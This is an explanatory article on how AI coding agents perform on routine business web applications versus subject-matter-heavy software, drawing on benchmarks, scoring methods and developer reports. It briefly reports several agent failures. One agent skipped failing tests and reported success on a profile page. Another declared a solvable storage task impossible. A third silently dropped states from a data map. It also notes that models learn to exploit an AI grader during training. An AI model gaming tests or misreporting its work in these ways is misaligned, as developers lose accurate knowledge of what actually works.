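# How AI Coding Assistants Perform Across Software Domains, from Routine Business Applications to Subject-Matter-Heavy Systems

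## What separates a routine application from a subject-matter-heavy system?

"Routine" and "difficult" each describe several properties of a program, and those properties do not always go together. AI coding assistants write, change and test software from instructions in ordinary language. Many people believe they do well on routine business software, the kind that stores records and shows them in forms, and less well on software that requires knowledge of a difficult subject, such as a chemistry simulation or a machine's control code. This is plausible, because there are many public examples of routine software and its faults are easy to see.

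Every current assistant is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, including public code, to predict how a text continues. Further training shapes it to follow instructions and solve problems. A model on its own only produces text, while a coding agent is a language model that can also read and edit files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. For example, it may change a function, run the tests, get an error message and try again. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the tools and files and runs this loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, notes that a test of an agent always measures the model and the harness together.

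### A room-booking system, with and without tax

A CRUD application is software that mainly creates, reads, updates and deletes database records through forms and pages. The name comes from the initials of those four operations and goes back to the early 1980s. A small hotel's reservation program is one example. It needs one database table, with a row for each booking and columns for the guest's name, the room, the arrival and departure dates and the price. Staff create a row when a guest books, read it at the front desk, update it when the guest changes the dates and delete it when the guest cancels. Each operation matches one command in SQL, the usual language of databases: INSERT, SELECT, UPDATE and DELETE. A web form collects the details, and a login restricts access.

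Even a program this small contains rules. Two bookings for the same room must not overlap, but one guest may arrive on the day another leaves. Anyone who has stayed in a hotel could state that rule.

The program might also have to calculate value added tax (VAT) for a guest from Germany who books a room in Amsterdam through a French website. Article 47 of the European Union's VAT directive, under the title *Place of taxable transactions*, taxes accommodation where the property stands, so Dutch VAT applies. The Dutch rate on overnight stays rose from 9% to 21% on 1 January 2026, according to the government's list *Taxes, charges, and levies*. A payment in 2025 for a stay in 2026 is already taxed at 21%, according to a notice in the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van het Beleidsbesluit gedeeltelijk uitstel overgangsregeling* (2025), so a programmer who reasonably picked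 the rate by the date of payment would get it wrong. A payment in 2024 for the same stay is still taxed at 9%, according to a document of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate.

Belgium doubled its VAT rate on hotel stays from 6% to 12% on 1 March 2026, but reservations made by 28 February keep the old rate if the VAT falls due by 30 June, according to KPMG's *Tax authorities introduce transitional arrangement for VAT rate increase on hotels* (2026). Suppose a guest reserves a room for €1,000 before tax in December 2025, stays in May 2026 and pays on arrival. The tax is €210 in Amsterdam and €60 in Brussels. If the guest stays and pays in July instead, the Brussels tax is €120.

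The table, the form and the login are the same as before, and the new rule takes only a few lines of code, but now nobody can tell whether the program is right without knowing some tax law. That makes it a subject-matter-heavy system, meaning software whose correctness depends on knowledge from outside programming, though it is still a CRUD application. The outside knowledge also goes out of date. *Digital platforms will be liable to pay VAT on rentals and transport* describes a planned EU change under which booking platforms will themselves owe the VAT on many stays of up to 30 nights, starting at some point between July 2028 and January 2030.

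### Five properties that vary separately

Five properties explain the differences between programs better than a two-way split into routine and subject-matter-heavy. The split explains little because one added rule can move a program from one class to the other while most of its code stays the same.

Familiarity is how much code resembling the task was probably in a model's training data. Booking systems and online shops are common in programming tutorials, so their familiarity is high. Outsiders can only estimate familiarity, because the developers of the leading models do not publish their training data. In the extreme case, the data include a benchmark's own tasks or solutions, which researchers call contamination. The model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

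Subject knowledge is what a competent programmer would have to learn from another field. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 119 programming tasks from 98 public code repositories in 20 scientific fields, and many of them require such knowledge. One task uses bedtools, a program that compares stretches of a genome. A short piece of sequenced genetic material can match the genome in several separate blocks, and the program has to add up the overlap of all the blocks before it decides whether the piece overlaps a gene enough to count. Code that evaluates each block separately runs without errors but gives biologically wrong results. In another task, from quantum chemistry, the units of a grid changed but the units of the cutoff applied to it did not.

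A model's training data can cover a subject but include little code that applies it. The Dutch transitional rule, for example, is public text that may well be in the training data, even if hardly any public code applies it.

Local knowledge is the rules, libraries and decisions that are known inside one organisation but absent from public text. A hotel group might send every price through a library its own staff wrote, and its clerks might know that status code 7 marks a guest who pays by voucher. None of this is hard to understand once explained, but a model cannot have learned it from public data and has to get it from the files at hand or from a person. Some companies also invent a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming or configuration language made for one kind of task. Public, popular DSLs are less of a problem.

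Size is how much code a system has, and integration is how many of its parts must be consistent with one another. In the tasks that Xu and colleagues assembled, an agent starts with between 174 and just over two million lines of code, with a mean of about 80,600. The reference solutions add only 118 lines on average. Much of the work in a large system is therefore finding where to make a change and keeping the neighbouring parts consistent with it.

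Programmers call work on a new codebase greenfield and work on an existing one brownfield. In a new booking system, the VAT rule is one function, but a running system already holds reservations and invoices at the old rate. *Dutch VAT increase for rental income in 2026*, a help page from the reservation software vendor Booking Experts, explains that confirmed bookings with a 2026 departure do not get a corrected invoice automatically, so staff have to open each reservation and create one. The software normally picks the rate by departure date, but periodic invoices have no date of stay, so it uses the invoice date. The page warns that a December invoice for January may therefore have the wrong tax, even with the new setting.

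The last property is ease of checking. A tester can spot faults in a booking form by filling it in, pressing the button and looking for the new row. Software can now do this too. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models build complete web applications from plain-language descriptions. To check whether each finished application works, it uses a browser agent, an AI system that operates the application through its pages.

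Tax software is much harder to check, because somebody has to interpret the law to know what the program should output for a given person. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) calls this the oracle problem. Its example uses US income tax brackets. A single person pays 10% on income up to $11,600 and 12% on the part between there and $47,150, so someone who earns $20,000 owes $1,160 plus $1,008, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on the whole income gives $2,400. One way to test without knowing the exact answer is to compare related cases, for instance by checking that a person with a higher income never owes less tax. Both the correct program and the faulty one pass that test. The paper therefore adds tests of how fast the tax rises on either side of a bracket's edge, which a program that charges a flat rate fails.

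Software had such errors before AI assistants existed. The same researchers cite two established tax programs. OpenTaxSolver misapplied the eligibility rules of a credit for low earners, and TaxSlayer blocked eligible people from claiming health-insurance credits. Subject-matter-heavy software is hard for people to build too, so an agent's low score does not by itself show a weakness specific to AI.

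The table below places five kinds of software on these properties. The ratings are illustrative judgements about a typical case, not measurements.

| Kind of software | Familiarity | Subject knowledge | Local knowledge | Size and integration | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room booking for one hotel | High | Low | Low | Small | Easy |
| The same, with VAT in several countries | High, except for the tax rules | High | Low | Small | Forms easy, amounts hard |
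| Open-source chemistry package | Low to medium | High | Low | Medium to large | Mixed: known physical laws help |
| Driver for a new chip | Low | High | Often high | Small to medium | Hard without the device |
| Insurer's in-house claims system | Medium | Medium | High | Large | Mixed |

If an agent does better on the first row than on the third, the difference could come from any of several columns. The second row helps narrow down the cause because it differs from the first mainly in subject knowledge and ease of checking.

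### How benchmarks turn work into a score

Most evidence about coding agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded in a set way. In a typical benchmark, the agent gets a codebase and a description of a bug or missing feature, and submits a change. The benchmark then runs tests, small programs that check whether the software produces the expected output. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, takes its tasks from problems that users reported in popular Python projects. According to Anthropic, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed.

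Hidden tests are grading checks that the agent cannot see while it works. They guard against code that fits only the visible examples. Xu and colleagues gave agents public tests to help with debugging, then ran private tests in a separate environment after the agents had submitted their work. All eight agents averaged above 93% on the public tests, but the best average on the private tests was 75.6%.

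The main figure reported is usually pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves on a single attempt. Agents vary from run to run, so one with a pass@1 of 75% might solve every task three times out of four rather than reliably solve three quarters of the tasks. In that case, Anthropic calculates, three attempts at the same task would all succeed about 42% of the time. Flaws in the benchmark also cause some failures. For example, Anthropic notes that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the test looks in one particular place.

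A score depends as well on how it treats partly correct work. The test average is the mean share of individual checks passed, so a program with 19 of 20 features working earns 95%. Complete success counts a task as solved only if every required check passes, and the same program earns nothing. Suppose an application has 20 features, an agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, and the failures are independent. The expected test average is 95%. The probability that the whole application works is

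0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. With five features it would be 77%, and with 100 features less than 1%. To deliver a fully working 20-feature application nine times out of ten, the agent would have to get each feature right about 99.5% of the time. Size can thus pull complete success down even if no single feature is harder than before.

Treating feature failures as independent is a simplification, because a wrong unit in one shared function can break ten features at once. Failures are then concentrated in a few applications, and more of the others work completely. An agent that gets 95% of features right on average could have a complete success rate anywhere from zero, if every application misses exactly one feature in 20, to 95%, if every application either works entirely or fails entirely.

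One agent can solve more tasks completely than another despite having a slightly lower test average. On the hidden tests of SWE-bench Science, published in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had a test average of 75.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had 75.6%. Yet Opus 5 completely solved 57 of the 119 tasks (47.9%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48 (40.3%). The choice of measure also affects comparisons between kinds of software. If web results are reported as test averages and science results as complete successes, the web results will tend to look better even where agents are equally good at both.

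## Why might templated business applications be easier?

At least five mechanisms could make a booking system easier for a coding agent than a chemistry package. People discussing AI coding often conflate them, but each leads to a different prediction, so evidence could count against one without counting against the others.

| Hypothesis | Prediction that evidence could refute |
|---|---|
| Repetitive code is easier to predict | Agents do worse when the same program has to take an unusual form, such as a rare programming language, although its logic stays the same |
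| Frameworks already contain the hard decisions | Agents do worse on the same application without its framework, and their remaining faults lie mostly in what the framework leaves open |
| The request nearly specifies the program | A detailed specification adds little for a booking system and a great deal for a chemistry package |
| Errors show quickly | Agents lose much of their advantage on web applications if they cannot run the program, and improve on difficult software if they get good tests |
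| Training by reinforcement favours tasks that a computer can check | Agents do well on difficult subjects with cheap automatic checks, and badly on the parts of routine applications that only a person can judge |

### How predictable is code?

Templated business applications may be easier because their code is repetitive, which makes it easier to predict, and language models learn by predicting text. The models read a program as a series of tokens, small units such as names, keywords and symbols. In a booking system, the token after INSERT is almost certainly INTO, because SQL allows little else. The table name that follows is harder to predict, but the rest of the program narrows it to a few options.

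Cross-entropy measures how well a model guesses on average:

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token given context)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The result is in bits. A token adds 0 bits if its probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and 3 bits if it was 1/8.

Suppose a model gives three tokens in a booking form the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. They contribute 0.15, 0.32 and 0.07 bits, an average of about 0.18 bits per token. Three tokens in an unusual simulation might get probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, which contribute 2.32, 3.32 and 1 bits, an average of about 2.2. Predicting each simulation token is then roughly as hard as choosing among 4.6 equally likely options (2 to the power of 2.2), while predicting each booking form token is close to having only one option.

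Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) used this measure in *On the Naturalness of Software* to test whether real code is as repetitive as everyday language. They used n-gram models, which are far simpler than today's models and count how often each token has followed the few before it. They trained on 90% of the lines in a Java project, tested on the other 10%, and repeated this for ten projects. With the longest contexts, English text still needed nearly 8 bits per token, while the Java projects typically needed 3 to 4 and some needed fewer than 2.

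Java's strict grammar could explain part of that difference, so the researchers also trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine. Cross-entropy was always higher on the other projects than within the training project, so each project has patterns of its own beyond the language's rules. Without punctuation and keywords, code is less repetitive than these figures suggest, but calls to common libraries stay very regular because programs of all kinds open and close files in much the same way.

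The most relevant comparison, in the 2016 journal version of *On the Naturalness of Software*, covers ten categories of programs for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Code needed 3 to 4.5 bits per token when the model had trained on the same category, and typically 5 to 5.5 when it had trained on the other categories. For web software the gap was more than 2 bits, so training on other web software made the correct token, on a geometric average, over four times as probable. This is only weak support for the repetition hypothesis, because the packages were C programs from a 2010 release and probably had little in common with business applications such as a hotel's booking form.

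A company's private code can be highly repetitive even though no public model has trained on it. Hindle and colleagues built a tool for the code editor Eclipse that learned from a project's existing files and suggested the next token. With two suggestions shown at a time, the tool and Eclipse's built-in suggestions together saved 61% more keystrokes than the built-in suggestions alone. About half of the successful suggestions were names specific to the project. An agent that reads a project's files can similarly pick up its conventions, which should narrow the performance gap between public and private code.

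### Predictable code can still be wrong

Predictable code is somewhat more likely to be correct. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* examined about 7,139 bug fixes in ten Java projects and found that faulty code tended to be harder for a language model to predict, and became easier to predict once programmers had fixed it. This is a tendency across many files, so it is weak evidence about any particular line.

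One reason is that cross-entropy is an average over tokens, so one badly predicted token hardly changes it. Suppose a correct VAT function has 1,000 tokens. A model gives 999 of them a probability of 0.95, but gives only 0.05 to the one that selects the right date for the tax rate. The cross-entropy is 0.078 bits per token, compared with 0.074 if every token had a probability of 0.95, yet the model will nearly always choose the wrong date.

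The more common pattern can also be the wrong choice. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2026) gives an example from MenuGen, a web application he built that shows pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. His coding agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, which seems reasonable, but users who gave Google and Stripe different addresses might never receive the credits they bought. The program needed a permanent identifier for each user. Accounts and payments are among the most routine parts of web software, so the mistake was not caused by a difficult subject.

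### Decisions that somebody has already made

A framework is a ready-made skeleton for a type of application. Django, a popular one for Python, can generate the CRUD pages from a description of the database table. The programmer does not have to decide how to build each query or keep a user logged in. The programmer mostly has to specify tables, fields and permissions, and a request for "a booking system for a small hotel" already implies many of these. An agent can fill the gaps with customary choices, which may well be what the customer wanted.

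In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. Essential difficulties come from designing the data, the relations among them and the rules they have to obey. Accidental difficulties come from expressing that design in a programming language and making it run within limits of speed and memory. Brooks thought that most of the remaining work was essential and that better tools could therefore give only modest gains.

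By his argument, if a share *a* of the work is accidental and a tool eliminates it, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Eliminating half the work doubles the speed, and a tenfold gain requires eliminating nine tenths. Templated applications should therefore benefit most, if somebody has already done the design.

In early 2026, the developer who founded iximiuz Labs, a company that offers tutorials and practice machines for programmers, described spending a full day redesigning one catalogue page with Claude Code. Porting the design to five similar pages then took 30 minutes, compared with an estimated full day by hand. That is 16 times faster, assuming an eight-hour day. The estimate is the developer's own, but the contrast between the first page and the next five is what we would expect from Brooks's formula.

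Brooks also listed three conditions under which a computer could generate a program from a statement of the problem: a few parameters can describe the problem, many methods of solution are known, and explicit rules exist for choosing among them. A simple CRUD application meets these conditions fairly well, but his own examples were sorting and solving differential equations. A mathematically demanding subject can still have established templates, so the framework hypothesis gives no reason to expect every scientific program to be hard.

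It is only partly right that models handle the accidental work and fail at the essential, because Brooks counted as essential a good deal that involves no deep thought. One of his four essential properties is conformity, the need to follow arbitrary rules laid down by other people and other systems, such as the Dutch VAT rate or a hotel's status code 7.

The founder of iximiuz Labs wanted to add Google's storage service to software that already stored encrypted data with another cloud provider, a task that was purely a matter of conformity. The requirements were exact, and a fast, thorough set of tests could confirm success. Yet Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex both failed after hours of work. Google's service uses different names for the labels that carry the encryption keys, and neither agent could work out how to sign requests to the service. Claude Code declared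 the task impossible. The next day, the founder had it build a simpler version without encryption and then add encryption, which worked in about an hour.

Agents can also do well on work that belongs to a program's essence. Choosing how to train a neural network is such work, because it is a design decision. In March 2026 the developer Simon Willison described Karpathy's autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments to find better ways to train a small language model. The agent can use an automatic score to see which experiments helped. Having a good result defined in advance therefore seems to predict an agent's success better than the distinction between essence and accident does.

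### Feedback during the work and during training

Checks can help an agent both during a task and during training. During a task, the agent can use a failed test or an error message as a signal to try again. During training, checks shape the model through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

Karpathy described the training procedure in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A model makes perhaps a hundred attempts at a problem with a known answer. If three attempts reach that answer, training makes every step in them more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy considers this a crude way to learn, since a long attempt gets only one mark, at the end. But it doesn't need an expert to demonstrate the solution, and it can find solutions that no person would have thought of.

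In a November 2025 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that such practice requires being able to start a fresh attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and reward each one automatically. Code with unit tests, which are small checks of individual parts, meets all three requirements. Where no mechanical check exists, developers can have another language model grade the attempts. Karpathy told Patel that this works for perhaps 10 or 20 training steps, but that over hundreds of steps the model being trained learns to produce answers that the grading model wrongly rewards.

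Training also depends on where AI companies focus their effort. Karpathy describes the tasks models do well on as "verifiable" and ones that "labs care" about. He suspects that chess performance improved so much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly because OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. Business software has obvious commercial value, which would help explain strong results on it even if its code were no more repetitive than other code.

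However, the training hypothesis does not clearly favour CRUD applications. A program that reads a file format, or a numerical routine with known answers, is easier to mark automatically than a website that has to be pleasant to use. If ease of marking is the main factor, agents should do better on some technically demanding libraries than on the interface of a routine application. Their performance on tax software would depend on whether experts had already written down enough cases with correct answers.

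An experiment could separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback by removing the tests while the agent works. If agents still did better on the kinds of task that companies can check automatically, training would be the likelier explanation. If the advantage vanished, feedback during the work would be likelier. Feedback alone is sometimes not enough. In the storage task, both agents could see from the tests that their code was wrong, but the tests didn't show how Google required requests to be signed.

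### What programmers report

Karpathy's experience with nanochat is a well-known case for the view that agents struggle with unfamiliar code. Nanochat, which he released in October 2025, carries out every step of building a small chatbot in about 8,000 lines. He said he wrote almost all of it by hand. According to a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, he had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful". He added that the project might be "too far off the data distribution", meaning too unlike the models' training data. Another Hacker News user joked that this is true of everything except interview puzzles and to-do lists built with the web framework React.

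A few days later, Karpathy explained to Patel that agents were very good at boilerplate, the standard code that programmers copy from project to project, but that nanochat had an unusual structure. Its training ran on eight graphics processors, which have to combine their results at each step. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has a standard component for this. Karpathy had written his own, and the agents' familiarity with the standard one became a hindrance because they kept trying to restore it. They also added error handling he did not want and called outdated functions.

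Agents did better on two parts of the same project. They helped write a report generator, which Karpathy regarded as closer to boilerplate, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. He was writing the tokenizer in Rust, which he did not know well, but he had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to compare the two. Although the subject was still the inner workings of language models, this time a working program already defined the right answer and plenty of public Rust code existed.

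Karpathy's assessment changed within months. In a February 2026 post that Willison quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By March, autoresearch had an agent experimenting on nanochat itself. In his spring 2026 talk, Karpathy said of that December that he could not remember when he had last corrected an agent's code. In the same talk, he described the e-mail mistake and a second failure. He had tried to reduce the training of a language model to the simplest possible program, but the models could not keep simplifying it however he asked.

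Karpathy joined Anthropic on 19 May 2026, according to 机器之心's *大神Karpathy用Claude的方式，原来是这样的？* (2026), so his later praise for its models comes from an employee, but one later project is still informative. *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that he spent seven hours with Claude Opus 5.5 building a map of the United States from the data of 31 federal agencies. The agent wrote 45,000 lines of code and fitted mismatched boundaries and file formats onto a single grid. It also silently dropped a few states and territories, as Karpathy noted. Reading and storing public files is ordinary work, but in a program that large even a missing state is easy to overlook.

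Other developers report success on non-routine software. In 虎嗅网's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic and so has an interest in its reputation, described an agent that ran for 11 days on a single instruction and rewrote a whole codebase from the language Zig into Rust. He advises developers to state the goal, the limits and the standard for completion, and to give the model a way to check its work.

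Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, used an agent to speed up Liquid, software that turns page templates into finished web pages. Hundreds of programmers had already worked on it over 20 years. Willison reported in March 2026 that about 120 automated experiments made it 53% faster on its benchmarks. He thinks the project would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 unit tests.

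In both projects, existing software defined the correct behaviour. Brooks would have called most of the work accidental, because translating software or speeding it up does not change its design, but that did not make the work easy for people.

In a comment on Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* (2026), a developer of reinsurance software (insurance for insurers) writes that Claude Code did well on a new project of their own and on fairly simple web pages, but failed repeatedly on the reinsurance code. Its largest change there worked for the one case in question and broke all the others. The developer blames a codebase that is "too complicated and messy". The new project was also smaller and had no older behaviour to preserve, so the contrast may not be due to subject matter, although it fits the expected pattern. Two other commenters, both working on new projects, say that code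 from agents has run in production without unusual trouble.

### Where routine applications stay difficult

The idea that a request nearly specifies the program assumes that customers know what they want. Brooks thought they usually do not, and that they cannot fully specify a modern system until they have tried some version of it. He also observed that companies increasingly bought standard packages for tasks such as payroll and changed their own procedures to fit. If he was right, the business software that companies still pay someone to write may be the software for which no standard product was good enough.

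The founder of iximiuz Labs tested a request of this kind on an existing system of about 100,000 lines. The task, "just CRUD" on paper, was to add a page where authors on the site could edit their profiles. The founder described in detail what authors should be able to do and left the implementation to Claude Code, which produced about 2,000 lines that worked but had around a dozen problems. The founder had asked for a check that each author's nickname was unique. Older records had empty names, which blocked the usual database rule, so the agent skipped the relevant tests and reported success.

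The developer then wrote a second prompt of 500 to 750 words listing every problem, but the agent fixed almost none of them properly. When the developer undid the change and gave instructions for one problem at a time, the agent did well. The whole feature took two working days, compared with an estimated week by hand. The customer's wishes were clear enough, but the request didn't explain how to fit them into a system with three years of history, so the developer had to supply that.

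Frameworks also cause problems because they keep changing. In benterix's forum thread on *No Silver Bullet*, another programmer argued that libraries save developers a lot of work but add accidental complexity through version conflicts and constant change. Old code stays online, so examples of an abandoned method can outnumber examples of its replacement. This may explain the outdated functions in Karpathy's project. An agent that can run the program and read current documentation has a good chance of noticing outdated code, so this objection is probably weaker than it was in 2025.

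A pass-or-fail test for whether a page looks right is much harder to write than one for whether a button creates a new row. Claude Code moved a sidebar and separated out a search box for iximiuz Labs without trouble, but it could not keep the search bar in the right place on a phone, even with a tool for inspecting the page in a browser. The difficulty of judging such qualities also affects training. Karpathy suspects that models write bloated and awkward code because their training does not adequately reward good taste.

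Security faults can go unnoticed even when every visible feature works. The profile page let authors enter links to their social media accounts, but the agent's code did not check what kind of links they were. An attacker could have saved a link containing a small program, which would have run in the browser of anyone who clicked it. Someone testing the form with an ordinary web address would have seen nothing wrong.

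## How well do agents build ordinary web applications?

By November 2026, the best coding agents could build small web applications from scratch that passed more than nine in ten tests of what a user can see and click. Results are much worse when researchers attack the finished application or have the agent keep extending its own code.

### From one page of text to a working site

The most detailed evidence comes from *Vibe Code Bench*, a benchmark run by the testing company Vals AI. It has 100 application descriptions, and the published scores are based on 50 of them. The descriptions cover personal tools such as a habit tracker, products a small-business founder might offer, such as a parking reservation site, and internal company tools, such as one for approving purchases. Product managers edited GPT-5's drafts and checked that each description states or clearly implies every tested feature.

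The agent gets a description of less than a page, a terminal, a browser and up to five hours. It cannot ask questions, but its instructions settle much of the design. They prescribe React, a web framework, and Supabase, a ready-made package that provides a database, logins and file storage. Test versions of Stripe and an email server are already running, and the agent has the access keys. The instructions also say to link each Stripe customer to a user account, which avoids the email mistake in Karpathy's MenuGen. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) note in *The Customer Is the Builder* that this preparation removes some setup work that a real customer would face.

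One example is Zeeter, a small social network with posts of up to 280 characters. The browser agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tests the finished site without looking at how the code is organised. In one test, it tries to publish a post of 281 characters, checks that Zeeter refuses it, and then publishes one of exactly 280. In another, it registers a user who writes a post, then registers a second user who follows the first. It then signs back in as the first user and looks for a notification about the new follower.

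A test passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An application's score is the share of its tests that pass, and a model's score is the mean over the 50 applications. The 90% rule is lenient for long tests. The 280-character test has six steps, so all of them must succeed, but the follower test has 11, so one can fail. Only one other Zeeter test covers notifications, and it also has 11 steps. In both, only the last step requires a notification to appear. A version of Zeeter whose notifications page opened but always stayed empty could therefore pass all ten tests.

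### From 20% to 94%

On *Vibe Code Bench*, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a test average of 20.09%. When the benchmark's paper appeared in March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex led with 61.77%. By 11 November 2026, the leaderboard showed Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.77%. All three ran in the same harness, OpenHands. Fable 5.2 took about 41 minutes and $22 per application. Much cheaper models have also passed the best result from March. The latest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 87.73% at 58 cents per application, and Muse Ember scores 83.70% at five cents, in under three minutes.

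In March, the top five models passed between 51% and 62% of tests on average, but only 8.8% of their applications passed every test, and 12.8% passed none. Vals AI still wrote in November that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. An application has nine or ten tests on average, so failing one lowers its score by about ten points. If all 50 applications had that many, Fable 5.2's average would be consistent with anywhere from about 40% to just over 90% of its applications passing every test.

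Small differences between the top scores mean little. Fable 5.2 leads Claude Sonnet 5.5 by only 1.4 points, and the leading models' scores in March had standard errors of four to five points. The automated tester also makes mistakes. In a check on 18 applications, it agreed with human reviewers on 86.4% of steps, while the reviewers agreed with one another on 89% to 94%. When a model scores above 90%, some of its remaining failures may be the tester's errors.

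The harness matters too. GPT-5.5 scores 69.85% in OpenHands but 58.19% in Codex, where it also stopped after 12 minutes instead of 32.

The developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) found a similar level of performance when they tested agents in August. Claude Opus 5 completed 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. This figure counts completed runs, so it is closer to a complete success rate than to a test average.

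### Logins, payments and missing features

In the March results, Vals AI sorted the failed tests of all 16 models by cause, leaving out applications that did not start. In 46.7% of the failures, the agent had not built a feature from the description. Another 20.4% involved logins and user roles, for example when nobody could sign up. In 14.8%, the application refused something it should have allowed, most often because of faulty database rules about which users may see or change which rows. Display and navigation faults made up 6.0%, and wrong data or server logic 1.9%, so losing track of information between pages was probably not a major cause. Weaker models contributed most of the failures, and the mix may differ for the models of late 2026.

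Applications that needed outside services did much worse. The table shows test averages from March 2026.

| Outside services | Applications | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 71.3% | 63.6% | 34.2% |
| Email only | 4 | 55.0% | 46.3% | 23.2% |
| Payments only | 2 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Email and payments | 7 | 29.6% | 41.6% | 13.5% |

Taking a payment through Stripe's own checkout page requires almost no knowledge of finance, but it is difficult to make the page, the server, the database and Stripe all show the same payment status. The drop suggests that integration is the problem, although the groups are small and the applications with payments may be harder in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with payments alone than with payments and email together, probably because of the two particular applications in that group.

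The 16 models averaged 18.6% on internal company tools, compared with 43.0% on personal tools. Approving a purchase request is no harder to understand than tracking a habit, but a company tool often has several kinds of user with different permissions, while most personal tools do not need a login.

Some problems were unrelated to the application's purpose. The application's browser code needs the database's address at build time, but some agents put the address in a setting that takes effect only when the program starts. Weaker models took many turns to fix this or never did.

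Agents that tested their own work in a browser tended to score higher. Across the 16 models, the number of browser actions per application had a correlation of 0.72 with the score. GPT-5.2 took about 26 browser actions per application and scored 53.5%, while the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex took about nine and scored 37.9%. This fits the hypothesis that web applications are easier because errors show up quickly. However, it does not prove that testing raised the scores, because better models may also test more.

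### Real requests, and programs written in one go

The descriptions in *Vibe Code Bench* are tidier than the requests people type. For *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected a week of requests from an online AI service and kept 1,572 that suited a plain web page. More than half were for entertainment or small utilities. One person wanted a minimalist, tomato-red Pomodoro timer, which is used for working in fixed intervals. Only 116 requests were for company back-office systems and 40 for online shops, so the ordinary web applications people ask for are often not CRUD applications.

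Liu and colleagues rated 12 models and two agents on 24 measures, including error messages in the browser, visual harmony and whether the page works on a phone. They weighted the measures by the preferences of 141 survey respondents. No model was best on all 24. The ratings are not test averages or rates of complete success. A language model judges whether a page has the requested functions by comparing the code with a checklist, without running it, so a timer that never rings could still get a good rating. In their survey of the field, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), Zhao, Sun and colleagues warn that benchmarks can put too much weight on appearance if they do not test function, because browsers make it easy to compare how pages look.

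A third benchmark, RAL-Bench, gives much lower scores, but most of its 38 projects are libraries and programmers' tools rather than web applications. Its web category consists of four libraries, including one that converts text in the simple Markdown format into web pages. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 16 models recreate these public Python projects from short descriptions. The models wrote each project in one go and could not run it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best test average, 43.9%, followed among the standard models by GPT-5.2 with 41.8%.

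Only 17.2% of the failures were projects that the testers could not install or load. The rest ran but gave wrong results, crashed or took too long. DeepSeek V3's Markdown converter, for example, turned the code for bold type into visible text. The absence of an agent probably explains part of the low scores, but GPT-5.2's average fell to 37.7% when it corrected its projects once using generated tests.

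Pan and colleagues also scored non-functional qualities, which concern how well software works rather than what it does. Their measure of maintainability, which is how easily programmers can change the code later, starts from the ratio *r* of the new project's index of simplicity to the original's:

M = r / (1 + r)

A project as maintainable as the original therefore gets 50%, not 100%. The 11 standard models averaged 33.5%, which corresponds to an index about half the original's. They averaged 34.5% for speed and 31.3% for use of memory and processor time. These two scores also partly measure correctness, because a project gets zero if it fails the relevant tests.

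The security score is much higher, at 87.4%, but it only reflects how many serious warnings a code scanner gives. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, shares the top security score of 97.4% even though it passed only 29.8% of the functional tests, probably because a scanner finds fewer problems in a program with little working code.

### Working applications that attackers can exploit

Attacking a finished program is a better test of security than scanning its code. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) does this for back ends, the part of a web application that runs on the server, stores data and answers requests. It combines 28 small back ends with 14 frameworks to make 392 tasks. The benchmark first runs functional tests to check that each program does its job, then runs exploits against it. For example, an exploit might hide a random string in a file that users should not be able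 to reach, then request that file with a manipulated name. If the program returns the string, it is insecure. A program counts as correct and secure only if it passes every functional test and resists every exploit, so the success rate gives no partial credit. The rate can still be too high, because a program may have weaknesses that none of the exploits test.

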